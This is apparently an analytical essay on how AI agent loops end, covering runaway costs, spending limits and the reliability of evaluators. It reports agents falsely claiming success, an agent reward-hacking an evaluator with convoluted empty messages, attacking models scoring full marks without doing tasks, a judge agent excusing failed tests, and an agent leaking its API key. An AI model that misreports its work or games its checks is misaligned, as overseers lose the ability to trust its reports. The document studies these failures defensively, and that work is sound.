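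The objection is stronger when training rewards a worker for how its runs end. If a success earns 1 point, a handover h points and a failed run nothing, a worker that maximises its expected score should hand over whenever its chance of success is below h. This encourages giving up if h is close to 1 and trying until the budget runs out if h is 0. The experiments above changed the tools and instructions of models that were already trained, so they don't show what training with a high h would produce.

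Removing an agent's option to stop and report a task unfinished would not prevent most of the premature stops described here, because those agents claimed to have finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents in simulated physical environments, the agent had made no measurable progress in 65 to 88 percent of false reports of success. Handovers can also produce false claims. When Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent.

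"Impossible" and "needs help" are therefore claims that need evidence, just as "done" is. The handover form used by Chen and colleagues asks for:

- the obstacle and the evidence for it
- what the agent tried
- why it needs outside help, and what kind
- when work can resume

A model that graded the completed forms found that they nearly always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7 percent only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. Software can supply much of that information. In the shop, the worker would name the test that contradicts a pricing rule and quote that rule, and the script would attach the current program and its latest test results. The owner could then correct the test and restart the loop from the saved program.

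## Runaway cost and enforced limits

A loop that runs past its proper end can become expensive quickly, because late turns cost more than early ones. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole history each time, including the instructions, earlier outputs and tool results. Suppose each turn is one call to the model and adds t tokens to the history. The first call processes t tokens, the second 2t and the nth nt. Over n turns, the model processes

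t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1)/2

input tokens. If t is 2,000, 50 turns take 2.55 million tokens and 500 turns take about 250 million. Ten times as many turns use almost a hundred times as many tokens.

In this formula, the growth of input tokens is quadratic, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total, although *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) calls the growth exponential. The paper found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat, and that using more tokens did not make success more likely.

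OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives an example in which the first turn costs about $0.001 and the hundredth about $0.50, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. That is about a 500-fold increase. If every turn added the same amount of text, the increase would be only 100-fold, so the example presumably assumes that later turns add more. No single request in the example is large enough to trigger a rate limit.

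### What caching and summaries change

Providers can store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt starts with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input for n turns costs as much as

t · n + 0.1 · t · n(n − 1)/2

fresh tokens. For 50 turns, this is 345,000 instead of 2.55 million, and for 500 turns it is about 26 million instead of 250 million. Caching therefore saves a lot, but ten times as many turns still cost 75 times as much. Beyond 21 turns, rereading the history costs more than reading everything new.

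*TraceLab* (2026) found this pattern in real coding sessions. Rereading the history made up 59.5 percent of the cost, even though it was billed at about a tenth of the normal price, while the model's output made up 11.2 percent. The median session cost $0.61, but a few very long sessions raised the average to $9.70. One session in a hundred cost more than $178.

A cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the software deletes an old tool result to save space, the provider has to process everything after it again. The cost formula in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) counts all of that text as fresh input.

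Summarizing the history at regular intervals makes the total number of input tokens grow only in proportion to the number of turns. If a model replaces the history with a 5,000-token summary after every 50 turns, 500 turns without caching take about 29 million input tokens, including those the model reads to write the summaries, instead of 250 million. The total still has no upper limit. *Beyond Token Savings* points out that a threshold for shortening the history limits the size of one prompt but not the total over a run.

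Shortening the history can also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool outputs increased the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

### Sub-agents and retries

A sub-agent is a separate agent that the worker starts for part of the task, with its own history. Splitting work this way can save money. Five sub-agents process 550,000 input tokens in total if each takes ten turns, while one agent that takes 50 turns processes 2.55 million. Restarting with an empty memory, as the Ralph loop does, saves tokens for the same reason. Ten sessions of 50 turns process 25.5 million tokens, about a tenth of what one session of 500 turns would process. The saving is smaller if every new session has to read the same files.

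Separate limits can permit very high token use because they multiply. Suppose each agent can take 50 turns and start four sub-agents, down to three levels below the first agent. That allows 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents, which can process 217 million tokens. If the outer loop can restart the whole process twenty times, the maximum is about 4.6 billion tokens. An owner who checks the limits one at a time may not notice this total, because none of them looks excessive by itself.

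### Loops without an effective bound

Some loops have no maximum. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a program can keep repeating costly actions, or actions that add to its stored state, without an effective bound. Such a loop may well end in practice, but nothing guarantees it will.

One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project for building AI applications. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot checks why each response ended. If the model requested a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a response without a tool request. If the model keeps requesting searches, the code keeps calling it, and each call sends a longer history. A developer who tried the program a few times might never notice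 this problem, because the model would usually stop requesting searches.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar loop. If the model returns an empty response, the software adds an instruction to "respond with a real output" and tries again, with no retry limit.

Many frameworks offer limits on turns or retries, but Hou and colleagues stress that a limit helps only if it covers the path that repeats. Suppose the shop's owner limits each run of the worker to 50 turns and lets a script restart the worker whenever a test fails. Each run ends within 50 turns, but the script can keep restarting the worker forever. The owner also needs a limit on restarts, or a budget that all the runs share.

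To find such failures, the researchers built a scanner that analyses Python code without running it. It works in three steps:

1. It translates the code and the framework's settings into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored state, exits and limits.
2. It connects these into a graph and searches for paths that lead back to their own start.
3. It checks whether each such path can repeat costly actions and whether an effective bound covers it. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a bound.

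The researchers scanned 6,549 projects from GitHub. The scanner found 340 candidate loops in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 narrowed these down to 74. Two of the researchers inspected each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had bounds that the scanner did not recognise, such as a step counter outside the loop. Of the confirmed failures, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents.

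The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of those scanned, but this figure does not estimate how common the problem is. Two other methods, one using Codex and one giving files directly to GPT-5.5, found seven failures that the scanner missed. The researchers tried these methods only on the 264 projects with candidates, so nobody knows how many failures the scanner missed in the other 6,285. The filtering step was also unstable. Two repeat runs kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures.

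The study also excludes loops that make no progress for reasons the code does not show, such as a worker that keeps trying the same wrong repair. These loops may waste most of the budget even if they have a bound. However, a confirmed failure is a loop that could run without end, and the study does not show how many have. A spending cap on the developer's account, which would not appear in the code, might also stop some of them.

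A scan is still a precaution that takes few tokens, about 4,200 per project, whereas Codex used 142,000 and found 50 of the 68 failures. This comparison favours the scanner because the 68 failures are the ones it found.

### $50,000 in under an hour

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the September edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 calls to online services in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

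Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details missing from Help Net Security's account. In his version, the agent was reconciling a ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. A formatting tool failed on that record, and the agent kept trying to correct it. He says the agent also had permission to write to the billing databases. These details are less certain than the figures because Churchill's article is a retelling and his company runs agents itself.

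The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at an average of about $3.30 each. Calls that expensive are unlikely to take only a quarter of a second, so many probably ran at the same time. A one-hour time limit would not have helped, and neither would a turn limit that each parallel process counted separately.

### What escapes each limit

An owner can set bounds on several quantities, which differ in where software can enforce them and in what escapes them.

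| Limit on | Where software can enforce it | What escapes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | The program that calls the model, before each call | Long turns, sub-agents with their own counters, and restarts |
| Time | The operating system or job scheduler, by ending the process | Many calls made in parallel, and jobs already started on other machines |
| Tokens | A gateway that every model call passes through | Charges for other services, and differences in price between models |
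| Money | The gateway or the provider, before it accepts a paid request | Charges that arrive late, and requests made through another account |
| Side effects, such as refunds or emails | The service that carries out the action, or its permission system | The cost of thinking and reading, and harmful actions within the limit |

The limits complement each other. A spending limit would have capped the accounting agent's bill, but the agent might have disrupted some transactions before reaching it. A limit on the number of ledger entries the agent could change would have reduced that damage without necessarily reducing the bill.

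Churchill recommends checking the budget before each paid action instead of afterwards. With parallel calls, the software also has to reserve money for those still running. Suppose a loop has spent $99 of its $100 cap, and 40 agents each request a call that may cost up to $3. If the software counts only finished calls, it lets all 40 start, and the total can reach $219. If it reserves $3 before each call and refuses any call that would take the total over the cap, none start. It can release the unused part of a reservation when a call finishes.

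Sub-agents should draw on the same budget as the agent that started them. Hou and colleagues want frameworks to provide such budgets by default, pass them along every repeating path and warn about paths that no budget covers. They also recommend limiting the size of the history, because it can fill the model's context before the loop reaches its other limits.

Spending caps are hard to set because session costs vary so much. In TraceLab's data, ten times the median cost is $6.10, which is less than the average session cost, so a cap at that level might end many long sessions that were doing useful work. A cap of $178 would leave 99 percent of sessions unaffected but let a stuck session spend almost 300 times the median. A cap for each kind of task can be tighter than one for all sessions, since a small pricing repair should never need the budget of a large migration.

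A circuit breaker stops a run when software detects a dangerous pattern, such as one task suddenly producing dozens of others. It can act long before the run reaches its spending cap, but only if the failure fits the pattern. A worker that repeats one moderately expensive call every minute may never trigger it, so the run still needs a cap.

### Attacks on the budget

Some people run up costs deliberately, which makes it especially important where a limit is placed. According to SC Media, the security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent reading a source designed to keep suggesting more topics. With a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker, the agent made one tool call at a simulated cost of $0.02. Without them, it made 500 calls, the maximum Forcepoint had chosen, at a simulated cost of $10. Stopping after one call does not show that the protected agent could still do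 legitimate research, and Forcepoint had not seen such an attack outside its simulation.

Attackers who steal an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying account, have caused much larger bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Another attacker got an agent at METR to reveal its key and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits were worth about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Limits inside the agent loop cannot stop this because the attacker never runs the loop. The provider, or a gateway that alone holds the key, has to enforce the cap.

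### Why an alert is not a limit

After a high-spending alert, spending continues until somebody acts. At the accounting agent's rate of more than $800 a minute, if the alert arrived after ten minutes and somebody took another twenty to respond, the bill would be about $25,000.

Responses often take longer than that. In a survey by the research firm EMA and the security vendor Cequence, 32 percent of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55 percent needed hours and manual steps (*New Cequence & EMA Research*, Global Security Mag). Cequence sells products for this problem, and the survey question was not specifically about spending. Still, an overnight loop would probably wait at least as long for a response.

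The alert may also go to the wrong person. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* quotes Forcepoint's Jyotika Singh, who wrote that "security teams rarely watch cloud billing dashboards" and that finance teams rarely examine how agents work. She recommends separate budgets for each key, user and team, which would at least show where the money is going.

The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) advises security teams to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate an attack. In a loop that resends its history, this ratio rises a little with every turn, so a runaway loop could become very expensive without triggering this alert.

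A billing control may not stop charges, even if it is called a cap. A Google Cloud customer received a bill of $18,000 despite a budget of $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, as Morales reports in *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget*. An attacker had sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key. A cap can fail this way if the software enforcing it relies on delayed billing data. An owner can test a cap before relying on it by setting it to a few cents on a test account and checking whether the provider refuses the next request.

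### What a cut-off run leaves behind

A limit can end a run in the middle of a change. The shop's worker might have removed the tax calculation from one file but not yet added it to another, leaving a program that charges no tax. To avoid this, the worker can edit a copy, and the script can replace the shop's program with the copy only if the copy passes the tests. If the run ends early, the shop keeps using the old program.

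Copies do not protect anything outside the project. Suppose an agent asks the payment system to refund $20, and the limit ends the run before the answer arrives. The record does not show whether the customer received the money. A new worker that reads the record may send the request again and pay the customer twice. The usual solution is to give every intended action a unique number and save it before sending the request. The payment system ignores any number it has already processed, so the new worker can safely repeat the request with the saved number.

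Ending the agent's process may also leave other work running. If the agent has rented a cloud machine or started a long job elsewhere, the charges continue. Churchill's company monitors background jobs separately for this reason. The program that enforces the limit needs a list of everything the agent has started so that it can shut it all down.

Setting two budget thresholds makes an orderly ending more likely. At 90 percent, for example, the software could refuse new tasks and let the worker save its files and describe the remaining work. At 100 percent, it would end the run even if the worker had not finished saving. The software has to be able to enforce the second threshold without the worker's cooperation, because a worker stuck in a loop may not respond to the first.

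### What evaluation costs

Checks also use up the budget. Suppose a model judge reads the full history after every ten turns of a 50-turn run. At 2,000 tokens per turn, it reads 20,000 tokens at the first check and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 300,000 across the five checks. That is only about 12 percent of the 2.55 million tokens the worker processes by rereading the history every turn.

Caching makes the judge much more expensive relative to the worker. Most of the worker's input is cached, so it costs the same as 345,000 uncached tokens. A judge that runs on a different model cannot use the worker's cache. If it has the same price per token and reads everything at the full rate, its input costs 87 percent as much as the worker's. At a fifth of the price per token, the figure is 17 percent, which is one reason to use a small model if it judges well enough. Caching what the judge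 has already read would also reduce its cost.

A test script needs no model, but its output can still be expensive. If the worker prints a 10,000-token test log on turn 10 of a 50-turn run, the software sends that log to the model on each of the 40 remaining turns, which adds up to 400,000 tokens before caching. The script can avoid most of this by returning only the failed tests and saving the full log to a file. It should still return enough detail for the worker to find out what went wrong without running the tests again.

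Running the cheapest check first saves more. Suppose a test run costs $0.01 and a model review costs $1. As in the earlier retry example, one attempt in ten is correct, and the tests accept 90 percent of correct programs and 5 percent of wrong ones. Only 13.5 percent of attempts then reach the reviewer, so checking costs about $0.15 per attempt, compared with $1.01 if both checks run every time. The same programs still pass both checks, as long as the reviewer's verdict does not depend on the test results. However, the reviewer no longer comments on programs that fail the tests, and those comments might have helped the worker repair them.

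The evaluator's calls should count towards the same budget as the worker's. Otherwise the evaluator can keep adding to the bill while the worker stays within its limit. The owner also needs to reserve enough money for a final check. If the worker uses the last of the budget on a repair, the repair may be correct, but nobody will have verified it.

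## Testing the evaluator before relying on it

Reserving money for a final check makes sense only if the evaluator usually reaches the right verdict. An owner can measure this by running the evaluator on results that are known to be right or wrong. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this for the official evaluators of several benchmarks. In the shop, their four kinds of test case would look like this:

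| Test case | In the shop | Right verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | A repaired program that a person has checked | Accept |
| No work done | The original program, with its bug | Reject |
| Near-miss | The checked program with one step altered, such as the rounding | Reject |
| Equivalent | A correct program that reaches the same prices in another way | Accept |

The owner can estimate the evaluator's false acceptance and false rejection rates by counting its mistakes. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers also deleted parts of the evaluator to see whether any verdict changed. If the owner deletes the shop's rounding test and no verdict changes, the collection contains no program that only this test catches.

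The official evaluators had many gaps. Zhang and colleagues examined 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. The evaluator judged every test case correctly for 89 of them. For 33 tasks it accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53 percent of a task's near-misses. The reference solutions for the other 24 tasks change nothing in the database, so an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, and 23 of these tasks had no other check. All 24 are airline tasks, so some of the airline runs that Advani counted as successes may have accomplished nothing.

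The MCP-Atlas benchmark uses the same model judge for all 500 of its tasks. The judge's verdict changed on 72 tasks when it scored the same input twice, and it rejected a correct paraphrase of the answer on 47 tasks.

A result that was meant to be wrong can turn out to be correct. To check Terminal Bench's official tests, researchers cut a task's reference solution short or damaged one of its output files. The tests accepted 44 of 133 such results. The researchers examined those 44 and found that 34 met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other ten exposed gaps in the tests for six of the 33 tasks the researchers were able to examine. Anyone who assumed that all 44 results were wrong would have counted 44 errors in the tests instead of ten.

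### What sixty correct rejections show

Suppose the owner runs the evaluator on 60 programs known to be wrong, and it rejects them all. If its false acceptance rate is a, the chance of this result is (1 − a)^60, which is about 5 percent when a is 4.9 percent. The owner can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 5 percent. A tighter limit requires testing many more programs.

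| Wrong programs tested, all rejected | Highest false acceptance rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the earlier retry example, an evaluator that accepted 5 percent of wrong programs led the loop to return a wrong program about a third of the time. Sixty correct rejections are too few to rule out that rate. To establish the 0.1 percent rate that made those retries safe, the owner would need to test the evaluator on about 3,000 wrong programs and see it reject them all.

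The calculation also assumes that the programs are independent. If the 60 programs contain only six different mistakes, with ten programs for each, they may provide little more evidence than six programs would. After six correct rejections, it is still plausible that the evaluator accepts up to 39 percent of faulty programs.

The limit also applies only to wrong programs like those in the sample. Suppose the evaluator never detects one kind of mistake, which appears in one wrong program in 200, and catches all others. A random sample of 60 wrong programs would include no program with that mistake 74 percent of the time, and the evaluator would look perfect. Inside the loop, though, every rejection pushes the worker away from the mistakes the evaluator detects. If half of the worker's wrong programs end up with the undetectable mistake, the evaluator will accept that half.

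### A flaw that appeared during training

Gaia2's evaluator did well on ordinary runs but failed under this kind of pressure. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as booking cabs and rescheduling meetings. The evaluator checks every action that changes something against a list of reference actions written by people. Ordinary software compares values that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model compares free text. The evaluator also checks the order and timing of the actions, but it doesn't limit how much the agent searches or reads.

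The researchers first altered the reference actions in ways they knew would keep or destroy correctness, and checked whether the evaluator's verdicts matched. They note that such tests catch only anticipated errors, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand and compared their evaluator with a language model that received the same criteria and judged everything itself.

| Evaluator | Agreement with the labels | Accepted runs that were right | Right runs that it accepted |
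| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Gaia2's evaluator | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These rounded figures imply that about 300 of the runs had failed. Gaia2's evaluator accepted one or two of them, while the language model alone accepted about a third. With one or two errors in 300, the evaluator's true error rate on similar runs could plausibly be as high as about 2 percent.

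Froger and colleagues also used the evaluator to reward an agent during reinforcement learning. On search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user an answer, the agent learned to send increasingly convoluted messages that contained no answer. The language model inside an early version of the evaluator accepted these messages. The researchers added a general check on message style, and the problem did not return in later experiments. Hand-labelled runs would probably not have revealed this flaw unless they came from an agent that had already learned to exploit it.

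### Attacking the evaluator and repairing it

An owner can create such pressure deliberately, before the evaluator goes into use. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, set one model to attack an evaluator and another to repair it:

1. Software moves the evaluator into a separate environment, which receives only the files the task requires.
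2. The attacking model reads the evaluator's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, the repairing model changes the evaluator or the list of files that the evaluator receives.
4. A reviewer rejects repairs that weaken the task's requirements. The repaired evaluator must also accept all the honest solutions collected so far, and a new agent must be able to solve the task honestly.
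5. The attacker starts again on the repaired evaluator, for up to 15 rounds.

GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and stronger models then tested whether they held. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results from three attempts per task under each condition.

| State of the evaluator | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help that succeeded | Attacks with a list of known exploits | Attacks with the evaluator's code |
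| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated from the worker | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

These rates measure how successfully agents can cheat when told to, not how often an ordinary worker would try. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attackers tested, also judged whether each pass was a real exploit.

The same repaired evaluator failed in 5, 12 or 63 percent of attacks, depending on what the attacker knew, so no single error rate applies everywhere. Replaying known attacks gave the lowest rate, probably because the repairs had closed those routes. A list of old exploits may also distract an attacker from finding new ones. Replaying old attacks helps check that a repaired gap stays closed, but it is a poor way to estimate how many gaps remain.

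Repeated attacks exposed problems that a single round of repairs left open. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks in advance and repaired the evaluator once, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, 83.3 percent of attacks with access to the code still succeeded. With repeated rounds of attack and repair, progress slowed over time, and the success rate was 76.8 percent after two rounds, 67.0 percent after ten and 63.1 percent after fifteen.

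The repairs were thorough only when the attacker used for them could read the evaluator's code. When it could not, 91.2 percent of attacks by an Opus 5 with access to the code still succeeded against the final evaluators. Removing the safeguards in the fourth step lowered the attack success rate to 57.5 percent, but it also lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 91.2 to 71.2 percent. An owner who counted only blocked attacks would therefore have preferred the evaluator without the safeguards.

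### Evaluators that agents write

All of this assumes that an evaluator exists, but many tasks come without one. The main aim of Zhang and colleagues was to have coding agents write evaluators for such tasks. The agent sees the task and its starting environment, but no solution and no attempts to judge. Their system, Veritas, gives it three kinds of help:

- a list of what the evaluator will be able to observe
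- a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as banking, law and airline operations
- nine principles for writing checks, such as rejecting a result that only claims success

They compared the verdicts with those of official evaluators, using only tasks and results that had passed their own examination. Their measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. They counted a missing verdict as an error.

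When all used GLM-5.2, Veritas scored higher than seven ordinary coding tools on all four benchmarks that had official evaluators. It scored 0.79 on tau2-bench, compared with 0.73 for the best of the seven, and 0.47 on Terminal Bench, compared with 0.39. These leads are uncertain because two runs of the same setup differed by as much as 0.08. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with reported results.

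On Terminal Bench, the evaluators written with Veritas rejected correct work more often than they accepted bad work. They rejected 97 percent of results where nobody had done any work and 89 percent of those that were cut short or damaged, but accepted only 45 percent of the reference solutions. If these rates held in a loop, a pass would make the odds that a result was right rather than damaged about 4 times higher (0.45/0.11), compared with 18 times for the shop's check in the retry example. The loop would also send the worker back to change more than half of its correct results. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the evaluators inside a loop.

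Many false rejections come from details that the evaluator's author had to guess. In one airline task, a customer wanted to use her full free baggage allowance. Because she was flying in basic economy, Claude Code wrote an evaluator that required zero bags, and it rejected a correct booking with one bag. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a rule that linked the allowance to her membership, and the new evaluator accepted the booking.

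Giving the author more information can also make it too strict. Without the nine principles, Veritas wrote more checks and rejected more correct results, and its score on tau2-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25. *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar effect in an agent that judged whole software projects. The agent chose among up to four versions of each of 104 projects, and the Qwen Team compared its choices with the results of the projects' original tests. Successive improvements to the instructions raised how often the agent chose the best version from 58 to 67 percent of projects, but still more detailed instructions lowered it to 60 percent. With so few projects, chance could explain some of this drop. The agent also sometimes repaired the worker's bugs before grading, or excused failed tests, until the team changed the agent's instructions.

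An evaluator can avoid guesswork by creating a test case with a known answer. One science task required a method for locating damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files contained a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. One evaluator accepted this placeholder because it only checked that the answer was a valid position. The evaluator written with Veritas altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points, then checked whether the method located them. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed.

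### Whether a fixed check can last

Repairs like those to Gaia2 and Terminal Bench may never be finished. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed check stays adequate as agents improve. Every check is a proxy for what people want, which they cannot specify completely. Optimising an agent against the check finds the places where the two differ, and a stronger agent finds more of them. The team concludes that evaluators have to develop along with the agents they judge.

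The team wants evaluators to be scalable, faithful and robust, and holds that most existing kinds meet only two of these requirements. A scalable evaluator is cheap enough to use as often as needed, a faithful one covers as much of the user's intent as possible, and a robust one stays accurate on unusual inputs and under pressure from a stronger agent. By the team's account, tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of the intent, model judges are cheap and faithful but easy to exploit, and expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow and expensive. The shortcuts in the team's own monitoring experiment suggest that tests are less robust than the team rates them.

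The claim that people cannot fully specify what they want is convincing for the appearance of a web page but much less so for sorting a list of numbers. The shop's pricing rules are between the two. The owner may not have thought about double discounts, but the kinds of discount are limited, and the owner can decide how they combine.

The claim about optimisation has good support, including the flaw in Gaia2's evaluator, but the team overstates it by calling reward hacking "inevitable". Skalse and colleagues, whom the team cites, stress that a hackable check by no means guarantees hacking. A stronger worker also tends to write fewer wrong programs for the tests to catch.

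In a footnote, the team appeals to Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This gives the team's conclusion little support:

- The theorem is about all programs, while a loop has to judge only the programs submitted for one task. If the shop accepted a finite set of possible orders and required each price within a second, software could in principle try every order.
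- An evaluator may reject any program it cannot settle. It can then avoid false acceptances altogether, at the cost of rejecting some correct programs.
- The limit is the same for weak and strong workers, so it cannot explain why a check would stop working as workers improve.

Formal verification is the clearest candidate for a check that stays reliable as agents become more capable. A programmer or agent writes a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, and a proof checker confirms each step. For instance, CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. A more capable agent can find proofs that a weaker one cannot, but no agent can get a sound checker to accept a proof of something false.

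The gap between the check and the owner's intent is then in the specification. A rule that no customer may pay more than the listed price is easy to state and prove, but a program that charges everyone nothing satisfies it. CompCert's proof does not cover the separate tools that assemble and link the compiler's output. So a proof gives lasting protection against false claims that a program meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification covers everything the owner cares about. The team's conclusion does not hold for narrow tasks where the specification does cover all of this.

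Some of the disagreement arises because training a model is different from accepting its work. A check that every attempt passes is useless for training because it no longer separates better attempts from worse ones, which the team counts as one way a check wears out. For the shop's owner, the check is still good if every program passes because every program is correct. The owner would have to change it when the pricing rules change, even if the worker stays the same.

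### Who checks the checker

Each of these tests relied on another evaluator. Froger and colleagues compared their evaluator with human labels. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to decide which attacks had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues compared generated evaluators with official ones, tested the official ones on constructed results, and settled the disagreements by hand.

Mistakes at one level limit what the owner can learn about the level below. If 2 percent of the programs labelled incorrect are actually correct, a perfect evaluator will accept them and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 2 percent. Adding another model to check the labels helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's. At some point the owner has to rely on something that no further evaluator has checked, and there are three main candidates.

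| Where the checking ends | Why it can end there | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A physical measurement | It does not depend on anyone's description of the result | Noise, delay, and any harm done before the measurement arrives |
| A proof checker | It is a small program that people can inspect closely and reuse for many tasks | Writing the specification and the proofs |
| A person's decision | The owner has the authority to say what the task requires | Time, fatigue, and mistakes about facts |

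Instruments, proof checkers and human reviewers are all fallible. Someone has to calibrate an instrument, and even a correct reading can measure the wrong quantity, as when removing email verification raised the number of signups. A proof checker can contain bugs, but the many projects that use it can share the work of finding them. People also miss errors, especially in long programs. The owner only needs a final check that is reliable enough given the harm a mistake would do.

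In the shop, the three endings suit different questions. The payment records show how much customers paid, and a proof could show that the program follows the pricing rules for every order. The owner has to decide what a customer with two discount codes ought to pay, because neither the records nor a proof can determine it. A further check can show that this decision was wrong only if it conflicts with something else the owner wants.

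The owner can also personally inspect a random sample of the programs that the loop has accepted. The worker produced these programs under the loop's real pressure to pass, which constructed test cases lack. If the owner inspects 60 of them carefully and finds none wrong, the owner can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of accepted programs are wrong. This limit applies only to the current worker, tasks and check, so the owner needs a new sample after changing any of them.
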